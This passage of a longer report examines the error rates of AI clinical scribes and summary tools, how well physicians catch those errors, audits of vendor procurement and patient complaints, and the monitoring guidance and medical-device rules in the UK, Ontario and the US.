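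Rating an image differs from reading a note, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which may not match a real product's error rate. Still, there are reasons to expect a similar effect with text. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training doctors to use scribes, argues that writing a note forces a clinician to set priorities and piece the facts together, while a fluent draft makes it easy to accept the text quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* says confident language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found that none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

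Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less watchful as a tool becomes more reliable. A better tool can still be safer overall. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and doctors catch half of them, so 10% of signed notes contain an error. If an improved tool makes errors in only 4% of drafts but doctors catch just a quarter of them, 3% of signed notes contain an error. Errors in signed notes fall by 70%, somewhat less than the 80% fall in draft errors.

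Other tests of human reviewers have produced higher detection rates. Fox and colleagues collected most of the figures in this table.

| Task | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find planted errors in AI-drafted messages | 20 primary care physicians | Each error caught by 25% to 35% of physicians |
| Find omissions in summaries, with the source alongside | Clinicians in the preliminary CARE study | 50.4% found |
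| Find missing words in radiology reports | 12 radiologists | 42% to 92% found, depending on the reader |
| Decide whether a note contains a wrong statement | Two physicians | 69% correct for one, 81% for the other |

The last two tasks are easier than checking a summary for missing facts. A missing word can leave a sentence visibly incomplete, and a doctor who only has to decide whether a note contains an error will sometimes guess right. These reviewers also knew they were looking for errors, while a doctor signing notes has other work to finish.

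### Correcting errors before anyone relies on the text

Physicians sometimes edit a draft without correcting its errors. In the message experiment, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, but only 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited. So for each error, between 4 and 8 physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

A clinician who spots an error has to correct it everywhere it appears. Clinical notes often state a fact more than once, so a doctor who fixes a dose in the plan may leave the wrong dose in the history. If the AI scribe has also queued an order for the drug, the doctor has to correct the order too.

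The doctor is usually the first reader of a visit note, so probably nobody relies on it before she signs it. That is less certain for hospital courses if the software produces drafts throughout the stay. MedAgentBrief generated 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. At most one draft per stay could become the final hospital course, so at least 890 drafts (70%) never needed a signature. A physician who read one of these before a ward round would have been using it as a chart summary.

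### Chart summaries that nobody signs

Chart summaries are short enough to read in full, but a reader who hasn't seen the record can catch only errors that conflict with something they know or that look medically implausible. If they find one, they may have no way to correct the summary for the next reader, who will rely on a summary which no one has signed.

Clinicians can check the summary against the record, but the summary is meant to save them from having to read the record. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* cites estimates that those who work in clinics spend nearly 80 minutes a day reviewing charts before appointments.

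In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues tested how physicians use a summary when they are free to check it. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with its source notes listed at the bottom.

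When physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, 51.7% of those about doses of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), and 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Physicians may have looked beyond the summary more often for the drug questions because mistakes there are dangerous, or because the summary did not contain the answer.

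Physicians answered these questions about as accurately when they used these summaries (88.0% correct) as when they used only the record (86.4%). However, Verma and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their result does not show that the physicians would have noticed a bad summary.

The physicians liked having the references, but they had to scroll to the bottom to use them. Some asked to see the source by hovering over a reference. They also suggested showing who wrote the information, which could help a reader choose between conflicting notes. Links like these make it quicker to check a claim that a reader already doubts, but the reader still has to decide which claims to check.

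### What physicians' own reports can show

François Grolleau and colleagues piloted MedAgentBrief on a 24-bed Stanford unit, sending drafts every morning to 11 physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. Over ten weeks, the physicians used edited drafts in 219 of the 384 discharges (57%), according to the conference abstract *MedAgentBrief development and prospective real-world evaluation of an LLM-based hospital course summarizer*. They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting inaccuracies in 20 and far more omissions than invented content. They thought 12 of the unedited drafts could cause harm. They expected the harm to be mild for 11 of these, and considered it unlikely for nine of the 11.

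They rated the remaining draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had already completed nine days of treatment and was taking the tablets preventively for an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have mistaken the tablets for unfinished treatment, although independent reviewers saw no risk.

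epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) explains where many of the omissions came from. Some events happened after the tool had written its overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes it read. In other cases, the model did not recognise a detail as important. A physician on the ward is likely to remember yesterday evening's events but may not know about a pathology result filed elsewhere.

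According to TechTarget, Grolleau and colleagues wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". They learned of the omissions from the physicians, so this has to be true of every omission they counted, and their data cannot show how many the physicians missed. If the physicians noticed an inaccuracy in only a third of the inaccurate drafts, their 20 reports would imply 60 such drafts. The Stanford physicians knew their patients and were asked to look for errors, so they probably did better than the physicians in the message experiment, but the pilot did not measure how much better.

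The feedback was also selective, covering 88 of the 219 drafts that physicians used but only 12 of the 165 they did not. If physicians tended to reject the worst drafts, the sample would make the tool look safer than it was. The scribe pilot by Taylor and colleagues has a similar weakness, since physicians assessed only 356 of 7,545 notes (4.7%).

A randomised trial can measure a tool's effect on working time without showing how many errors clinicians miss. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft DAX or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Physicians' reports of such inaccuracies show that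 review catches some errors, but not how many it misses.

### Changing how clinicians review drafts

Hospitals could ask clinicians to check allergies and medicines with particular care, because errors in these formed the largest group in Fox and colleagues' census of three scribes. A doctor could recall or look up the patient's allergies and medicines before opening the draft, then check that each appears correctly. She would be answering specific questions instead of searching generally for missing information, the same change that helped automated judges detect omissions. But allergy and medicine errors made up less than a fifth of the findings, and a doctor who concentrated on them might pay less attention to others, such as a planned ECG recorded as done. Automated flags could direct her attention to some of those other errors.

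Vendors could also make cautious wording the default. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* asked for this, and one expected it to mean fewer corrections. Cautious wording also limits the damage when a clinician misses an error, because a mistaken "possible ulcer" is less misleading than a mistaken "ulcer". However, it could make a firm diagnosis sound doubtful.

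A second reader could catch some of the errors the first misses. If two physicians had reviewed each message in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, and each had independently missed an error 65% to 75% of the time, both would have missed it 42% to 56% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an error that is hard for one physician to spot is often hard for another. Each might also check less carefully knowing the other is checking too. Without the recording or the patient's record, the second reader can judge only whether the note is plausible.

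Some organisations already combine AI drafts with virtual scribes, who work on the notes remotely. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study in which this arrangement reduced clinicians' work outside normal hours by 41.7%. This suggests that a second person need not add to the doctor's workload, but it does not show that the notes were more accurate.

Patients can also check visit notes. A patient knows without a transcript that she never mentioned an aspirin allergy, that nobody examined her during a telephone call, or that she has not yet had an ECG. She may be less able to spot a wrong dose or a missing warning sign. If she sees the note only after the doctor signs it, someone may already have acted on an error. Patients who are very ill or cannot read the language of the note would get less protection.

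### Checking time and time saved

Scribes save so little time per visit that a small amount of extra checking could cancel the saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, which linked scribe use to 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, this is 48 seconds per patient. If the 16 minutes already account for current checking, one more minute per note would take her more time than the scribe saves.

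The randomised trial found a modest benefit for one of its two products, Nabla, which reduced documentation time by nearly 10% compared with usual practice across 72,000 visits, the trade magazine 24x7 reports. The researchers caution that the trial was short and took place at a single academic medical centre, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled results on documentation time and found that scribes saved time on average, but the range of uncertainty included no saving.

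Simulations show larger savings on documentation, but not necessarily shorter visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, the share of a simulated primary care visit spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% with a scribe, but the visits were not significantly shorter. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted messages could mean more editing for physicians.

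Checking every claim in a hospital course against the record would take far longer than doctors have. The clinicians who judged statements for VeriFact needed nearly two and a half minutes per verdict, so checking a summary with 30 claims would take more than an hour. Liang estimates that writing a whole discharge summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. A doctor who knows the patient would check faster than the VeriFact clinicians, but would still have to choose which claims to look up.

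In the Stanford pilot, physicians thought MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per summary. The hospital's time logs covered seven physicians. Five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The researchers think physicians overestimated the saving because revising a draft felt easier than writing from scratch. That ease could be a warning sign, because it may come partly from not checking the draft very hard.

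The physicians did report less exhaustion, and their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. However, two of the ten who completed both surveys got worse, and the pilot had no comparison group. Doctors who are less tired may review drafts more carefully. But Grolleau and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving doctors more patients, which would also leave them less time to check each draft.

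## How hospitals and health services test and monitor these tools

A doctor who corrects a wrong drug name in an AI-drafted note can't tell whether the error is rare or recurs across the hospital. A hospital or health service can find out by testing competing products on the same consultations, comparing samples of notes with their sources, and collecting reports from everyone who spots an error.

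### Testing, sampling and reports

To test a product before buying it, a hospital runs it on recorded consultations and checks its notes against what the speakers said. Evaluators know in advance what the notes should say, and they can include hard cases, such as drugs with similar names or a doctor who changes her mind. But they test only the version the vendor supplies, and small tests often miss problems. If an AI scribe gets a drug wrong in 5% of consultations, a test with two consultations has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.95²), and a test with 50 has about a 92% chance.

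Sampling during use means picking real drafts at random and comparing them with the recording or the patient's record. It can reveal faults that come from the hospital's own microphones, patients and templates, or from a software update. If reviewers check both the draft and the signed note, they can also measure how well clinicians review, which purchase tests and error reports can't do. For example, if 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and 12 of those errors remain after signing, clinicians caught 40% of them. Sampling is laborious, though, and will probably miss rare errors. An error that affects one note in 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

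Reports from staff and patients can concern any note, so they can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. But someone has to notice the error and report it. If clinicians notice a third of 1,000 errors and report one in 50 of those, the hospital receives about seven reports. Without other evidence, the hospital also can't tell whether a fall in reports means that the product has improved or that people have stopped looking for errors.

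### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

Before Ontario approved its 20 scribe vendors, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed the resulting notes. In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario published the evaluators' comments on the approved products, all 20 of which had produced at least one kind of inaccuracy.

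| Problem in the notes | Approved scribes |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Key details about mental health missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Mental health issues, or key details about them, missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some of the invented content could have affected treatment. Notes included referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and a statement that "no masses" had been found. The next doctor might take that as the result of an examination and not examine the patient.

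The table counts products, so it doesn't give the share of notes or sentences with an error. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe gets drugs wrong in practice. If errors were independent, each product would need roughly a 37% chance of recording a wrong drug in any one consultation for 12 of 20 to fail. More likely, one recording contained a drug name that was difficult for many of the systems. That would still be useful to know, since doctors prescribe such drugs every day.

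Accuracy had little effect on which vendors were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%) in the scored stage of the bidding, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy and 136 of the 159 for local presence. Vendors needed 371 points to be approved, but no criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

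Vendors also produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but evaluators never saw the software run. The Auditor General warns that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result. If any vendor did so, the published results make its product look better than it was.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That argument is weak for accuracy, because vendors met the mandatory criteria, including the one on producing comprehensive notes, by declaring that they complied.

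### The replies to the audit

The Ontario tests involved products from 2024, so their figures should not be treated as error rates for today's products. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, raises this objection in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), as does Henry Li, an Edmonton emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*. But Fox and colleagues found that newer scribes still made these kinds of mistake in notes from the summer of 2026, and Falk himself says that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate.

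The age of the products also doesn't justify the scoring, which would have given accuracy 4% of the points regardless of the technology. If products improve so quickly that a two-year-old test is obsolete, a health service needs to repeat its tests.

Ian Pun, a family physician in Scarborough, Ontario, who built his own scribe, goes further than Falk. He told Glauser that it doesn't hallucinate when he instructs it to use only the transcript and infer nothing. His experience alone can't establish that, since he would know only about the fabrications he noticed. In the San Francisco emergency department study, GPT-4 still made up follow-up appointments despite a similar instruction, although the study used a 2023 model.

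Some people also point to clinicians' review of every note as a safeguard. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compares the task to correcting a medical student's notes. Review does catch errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser about two notes he had corrected. One had Iraq in place of Iran, and the other listed a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining.

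These examples can't show how many errors other doctors miss. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The fact that doctors review drafts is also a poor reason to give accuracy so little weight when choosing a product, because a less accurate product leaves busy doctors more errors to find.

Falk's remaining objection is that the audit covers procurement, not current use. That is a fair reply to anyone who cites the audit as proof that scribes have harmed patients in Ontario, but it does not answer the criticism of the procurement. Testing is meant to find errors before patients are exposed to them, and these tests found errors in every approved product but had little effect on the outcome of the procurement.

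Falk also argues that doctors will turn to consumer tools if governments do not run a formal programme. An incident in the audit supports him. In September 2024, before the approved list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded patient information at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. This is a good reason both to have an approved list and to choose the products on it carefully.

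### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which it published in July 2026, draws on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts from the public. Its warning received wider attention on 31 August, when the Guardian described some of the errors.

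In the most striking case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays the Guardian's report, the scribe dropped "null" and the patient heard that they had the condition.

Stanciuc describes three other cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

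Cases like these are evidence about clinicians' review as well as the software, because when a patient finds an error in a finished letter or record, whoever was responsible for checking the draft has missed it. But 44 accounts from people who chose to respond can't show how often this happens. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do. One person told the organisation that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

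Errors in NHS records are also not new. One in four adults in an earlier survey for Healthwatch England had spotted a mistake in their records, according to *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* in Pharmacy Business.

Stanciuc calls the patient the person least equipped to know what the note should have said. That is true of the demyelination result, which a patient could hardly question without seeing the original, but less true of the Prozac error, because patients usually know which medicines they take. One person who noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary was a healthcare professional. The provider eventually corrected the error and called it a typo.

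To check for a scribe's mistakes, patients also need to know that one was used. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably did not involve one, but where one was used without the patient's knowledge, the patient would have had no particular reason to look for its mistakes. Someone with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that AI notes in the NHS app did not match what they had meant to say. People whose speech a scribe is more likely to misinterpret may also find it harder to get the notes corrected.

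Healthwatch England wants services to tell patients whom to contact about an error, and it wants regulators to agree on how clinicians should check summaries. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the content.

### What incident reports reveal about harm

Official reports of problems with AI scribes are scarce. HSJ (2026), a magazine for NHS managers, found that the UK medicines regulator had received five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card scheme in the year to early May 2026. They concerned incorrect information, patients' consent and errors in saving files. HSJ also looked for 23 registered scribe suppliers on the reporting website and found only three. The regulator said people could have used a separate form, and then added the other 20 suppliers to the website.

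Clinicians see many more problems than that. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, included 141 who used an AI scribe. Of these, 45 (32%) said errors occurred often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors with significant to critical implications. Still, 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than their standard ones. The GPs may have corrected the serious errors before signing, and many would see no need to report an error that never reached the record. But if clinicians report only the errors that reach the record, the people monitoring safety learn little about the risks that clinicians are containing.

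Feedback that hospitals collect themselves can be more informative. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed user comments on one scribe. Some physicians said it reduced the typing mistakes they made while listening and writing at once. Others reported wrong immunisation records and invented diagnoses, examinations and medications. Hospitals can use such comments to decide which kinds of error to sample for, but not to estimate how often those errors occur.

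Serious errors have reached patients' records and letters, but it is not yet known how often they injure anyone. The patient who was wrongly linked to demyelination received false news about their health, and the person with the wrong diagnosis called the experience traumatising. Neither Healthwatch England nor HSJ describes a confirmed physical injury, but with so few reports, this is only weak evidence that the tools are safe.

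England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating how AI scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to patient harm in acute hospitals for adults, and who is accountable for their safety. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* describes the inquiry. HSSIB launched the investigation because adoption was accelerating before anyone fully understood the risks. It also found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to rely on.

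The investigation is at an early stage, and HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. According to Titcombe, who runs the charity Patient Safety Watch, the government has proposed abolishing HSSIB and moving its functions to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services. Sir Bernard Jenkin, an MP who opposes the change, argues that no other healthcare body can investigate independently of regulation and enforcement. Staff may be less open about a missed error with an organisation that can also penalise their hospital.

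### NHS England's guidance

Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (current version published July 2026), an organisation that adopts a scribe should name a clinical safety officer and complete the documents required by DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that introduce health software. These include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the organisation has controlled the risks.

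An entry in the log might describe a scribe leaving out a drug allergy, list possible causes, such as an inaudible answer, and state the harm that could follow. If the only control is the doctor's check of the note, the safety case needs evidence that doctors notice missing allergies. Writing this down makes the organisation justify an assumption it might otherwise not examine.

NHS England also asks for several kinds of continuing check:

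- regular audits of clinical documentation, along with reviews of incident reports and system performance
- monitoring data that the organisation collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer
- confirmation that the product works for people with different accents
- training on how to speak for the microphone and on the continuing duty to review and revise the output

Such training could cover techniques Canadian doctors already use, like repeating key details back to the patient, spelling out the names of medicines, or saying both the brand and generic names. This gives the software a second chance to transcribe a word correctly and the patient a chance to object.

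In a letter to hospital leaders of the same date, NHS England adds that contracts should let organisations audit a supplier and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates its AI model. The rules also apply to pilots, which can last at most four months.

The guidance covers most of what a careful hospital would want to do, but leaves each hospital to define its own measures of accuracy. Two hospitals could both follow it while one reads 20 notes a year and the other reads 200 a month. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* reports that research participants also called for audits and spot checks.

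The national register of suppliers gives buyers limited help. Vendors certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the requirements, without endorsing any product. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed 121 scribe products on the market and found that buyers had to contact the vendor or arrange a demonstration to access 51 of them (42%). It concluded that clinicians may struggle to verify whether a tool meets NHS safety standards. The register has improved visibility since then, but self-certification still cannot replace testing a tool on the hospital's own consultations.

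### Guidance and certification in the United States

The Joint Commission, the main organisation that accredits US hospitals, wrote *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, ask vendors how they tested their products, and train staff. It also recommends that hospitals monitor tools locally after introducing them and share safety incidents confidentially with an independent body, so that others can learn from them. Reporting is voluntary, which the two organisations say will avoid a burden that could hold back innovation. The scarcity of Yellow Card reports suggests that voluntary reporting may capture only a small share of the errors.

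The guidance's most important advice for summaries is that hospitals should frequently check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, but can check those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" periodically. An AI scribe looks like a documentation tool, but the next doctor may prescribe based on its note. A chart summary is even closer to the decision, because a clinician may read it just before seeing the patient. The guidance also tells hospitals to ask how close a tool is to care decisions and what could go wrong if it performs badly. These questions are a better basis for setting the schedule than whether the tool produces documents.

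*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in a paediatrics journal, notes that the guidance leaves many details to healthcare organisations. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the Coalition has since published more detailed playbooks on subjects such as risk assessment and vendor oversight.

The Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification in June 2026. According to 24x7, it covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, but does not certify individual products. The following month, Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026) announced that the New Jersey organization was the first health network to earn the certification. Patients there can infer that the network has a process for overseeing its AI tools, but not how often its AI scribe gets a drug wrong.

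### Monitoring in practice

Duke combines several kinds of evidence to oversee Scout, its tool for searching and summarising records. During the pilot, researchers checked some of the automated checker's verdicts by hand. Without these manual checks, Duke could have spent time fixing errors that Scout had not made, or concluded that the tool was worse than it was.

After the launch, Duke tracked use and costs. Yeh and colleagues also classify the instructions that users type, for instance by whether they ask for a particular length, format or reading level. A hospital can use this information to decide what to test. If many users type short requests such as "summarize osteoporosis history", a test of long, carefully worded prompts would be a poor guide to what they receive. But a hospital can't determine from records of use whether the answers were right.

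*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a more continuous approach for an AI agent built into a record system. It combines controlled experiments, validated scoring guides, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking. Each can catch problems that another misses. Technical monitoring can detect a failed connection to the laboratory system, but not a wrong dose in a fluent sentence. A clinician may notice the wrong dose, and reviewers using a fixed scoring guide can then check whether similar errors occur elsewhere.

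The researchers argue that hospitals can't leave quality monitoring to later audits or users' complaints, and they find that published work on AI scribes has concentrated on efficiency. One monitoring plan they cite, covering 20 clinicians and 8,527 consultations, measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A hospital that tracks only those outcomes could record a success even if its clinicians were saving time by checking the notes less.

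Privacy rules can make it harder to check a sample of visit notes. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* reports that, under NHS England's guidance, organisations should typically delete recordings and transcripts once someone has verified the summary. After that, a reviewer can judge whether a note is plausible but can't check it against what was said. The guidance allows organisations to keep the material if they have a clear justification, such as monitoring performance. A hospital therefore has to choose its sample and arrange to keep those recordings securely before the routine deletion. It also needs to save the unedited drafts if it wants to know which errors clinicians corrected.

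The source documents for a chart summary stay in the patient's record, but staff keep adding to that record. A reviewer who checks a summary a month later needs to know which documents existed when the software wrote it. Otherwise, the absence of a test result that arrived the next day would look like an omission.

Notes sampled in March may not show how a tool performs after the vendor replaces its model in April. A hospital that keeps the recordings from its purchase test can run them through each updated version and compare the new notes with the old ones. If a scribe recorded the wrong drug in one of 50 test consultations before an update and in eight afterwards, the hospital would have good reason to delay the update, and could do so before a patient received the wrong prescription.

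## What the law expects and when a summary tool is a medical device

Hospitals have to test AI scribes themselves partly because the law may require little of the manufacturer. Its requirements depend on whether the product is a medical device. In Great Britain, the maker of a device must plan how to monitor it, investigate and report serious problems, fix them and inform customers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). These duties do not apply to a scribe that is not a device, so more of the work falls to the hospital and the clinician who signs the note.

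### Intended purpose

Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its manufacturer describes in the label, instructions and advertising. Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a device if its purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. For example, a spreadsheet is not a device just because a doctor calculates doses with it, but the same formulas would be a device if they were sold as an insulin dose calculator.

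A disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not settle whether a product is a medical device if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, for instance on its website or in a sales presentation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, takes this position in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation.

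Language models complicate this because they can do things their manufacturers never advertised, such as adding a diagnosis that was never discussed. According to the MHRA, unintended outputs, including hallucinations, do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. A scribe that invents a diagnosis by mistake therefore does not become a medical device for that reason alone. The agency still expects manufacturers to keep a product's behaviour within its stated purpose, and to reduce known hazards such as hallucination through design or other protections before relying on warnings.

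### Where the MHRA draws the line

The guidance gives nine examples.

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Sorts information into lists, such as current medicines, for the clinician to confirm | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions the speakers named | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the record or the conversation, for the clinician to edit | No |
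| Summarises a consultation and offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Saves notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses based on the conversation and test results | Yes |

The scribe that only summarises appears twice, once as a medical device and once not. The software is identical in both cases, and only the advertising differs. A hospital therefore can't tell from a demonstration alone whether a scribe is a device, and also has to read the sales material.

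The example about codes covers matching a code to a diagnosis the doctor has stated, but not deducing the diagnosis. If the doctor says "type 2 diabetes", a scribe can suggest the code for it and stay outside the device rules. A product designed to suggest the diabetes code when the patient only mentions taking metformin would be deducing the diagnosis.

The rules are less clear when a scribe often makes such deductions but its manufacturer doesn't advertise them. In a stomach pain consultation described by Vachhani and colleagues, the AI note listed peptic ulcer disease although the doctor had never named a diagnosis. A manufacturer that promoted this ability would probably be selling a medical device. One that said its product only summarises would be failing to keep the product within that purpose, but the MHRA does not say how often this can happen before the purpose itself is in doubt.

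The MHRA's guidance covers voice products, so its nine examples do not include chart summaries. The closest example is the discharge summary, which can include information from the patient's record. By the same reasoning, a tool that only condenses existing records would not be a device either. But in the MHRA's example a clinician reviews and edits the draft, whereas the reader of a chart summary may never approve it.

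Medical devices also fall into risk classes. An independent body has to certify a product in class IIa or above, while a manufacturer can register a class I product on its own declaration. Software is in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes providing decisive information for a diagnosis or claiming to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. The MHRA gives the example of a tool that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, where the clinician is meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. Most other scribes that count as devices would be in class I.

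### The change from 2025

A year earlier, in June 2025, NHS England had instead notified providers that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least class I status, according to SSLMCS, a body that represents GPs. The requirement did not cover scribes that only transcribed. Suppliers also needed class I registration to join the national register, the Royal College of Physicians says.

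The law did not change between the two dates. Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that NHS England's earlier guidance treated scribes as medical devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose. People could disagree about whether a visit note has a medical purpose. The MHRA has now said that it does not, and NHS England has updated its guidance to match.

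Hospitals lost less independent scrutiny from the change than it might seem, because nobody outside the company has to certify a class I product. Losing the manufacturer's duty to monitor the product and report serious problems matters more, because the MHRA already receives very few reports about scribes.

### The dispute over summarising

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, has objected to the MHRA's position, partly because relying on intended purpose means that similar products can face different rules if their makers market them differently. The MHRA's examples confirm this. However, the regulations define a device by its intended purpose, so this criticism is a reason to change the law and does not show that the MHRA misread it.

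The more fundamental disagreement is whether writing a summary is administrative work. The MHRA says it is, however useful the summary is to a doctor making a decision. It compares the task to digitising a printed medical text and to summarising a meeting of clinical experts.

The first comparison is weak because a digital copy keeps everything in the original, while a summary leaves out most of its source. The College calls scribes "inference machines" because they select which information is important enough to include. That selection can affect treatment even when the software recommends nothing, for example if it leaves out a drug allergy. Summarising a meeting also involves choosing what to include, but that comparison relies on such choices being clerical, which the College disputes.

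The College's argument that a summary which informs diagnosis or treatment is effectively decision support could also apply to referral letters, printed forms and screens of test results, since these inform treatment too. A rule based on influence alone could therefore make a word processor with a letter template a medical device. Regulators could instead cover software that selects clinical content, but they would then have to decide whether that includes a record system that shows only the latest five blood tests.

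All five of the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices include review by a clinician. This fairly describes how manufacturers intend people to use these products, but it is much weaker as evidence of safety, because physicians missed most of the faulty drafts in the experiment with AI-drafted messages. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to design out hallucinations, but this is hard to enforce for these products because device duties don't apply to them.

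The Royal College of Physicians expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and on trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. Its digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, warns that failures could damage confidence and lead to stricter rules later. She also fears that the NHS will end up with separate tools that can't work with patient records or help to order tests. That fear seems overstated, because the MHRA allows scribes to draw on the record without being classed as medical devices, and a company whose product chooses tests can still sell it as a device.

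### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA had already set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent panel, in September 2025 to advise on whether its rules suited AI. Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and professor of regulatory science, chaired the panel, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Among respondents to the panel's earlier research, 73% disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, according to the news site HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

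The Commission's main conclusion was that regulators should oversee AI throughout its working life instead of relying on one assessment before it goes on sale. Several of its recommendations could affect summary tools:

- a clearer definition of when software is a medical device
- a classification system that deals with the weaknesses of self-declared class I registration
- staged authorisation, in which a new product starts under close supervision, like a learner driver
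- public information about the safety of each AI device, including incidents
- fines for manufacturers that break the rules
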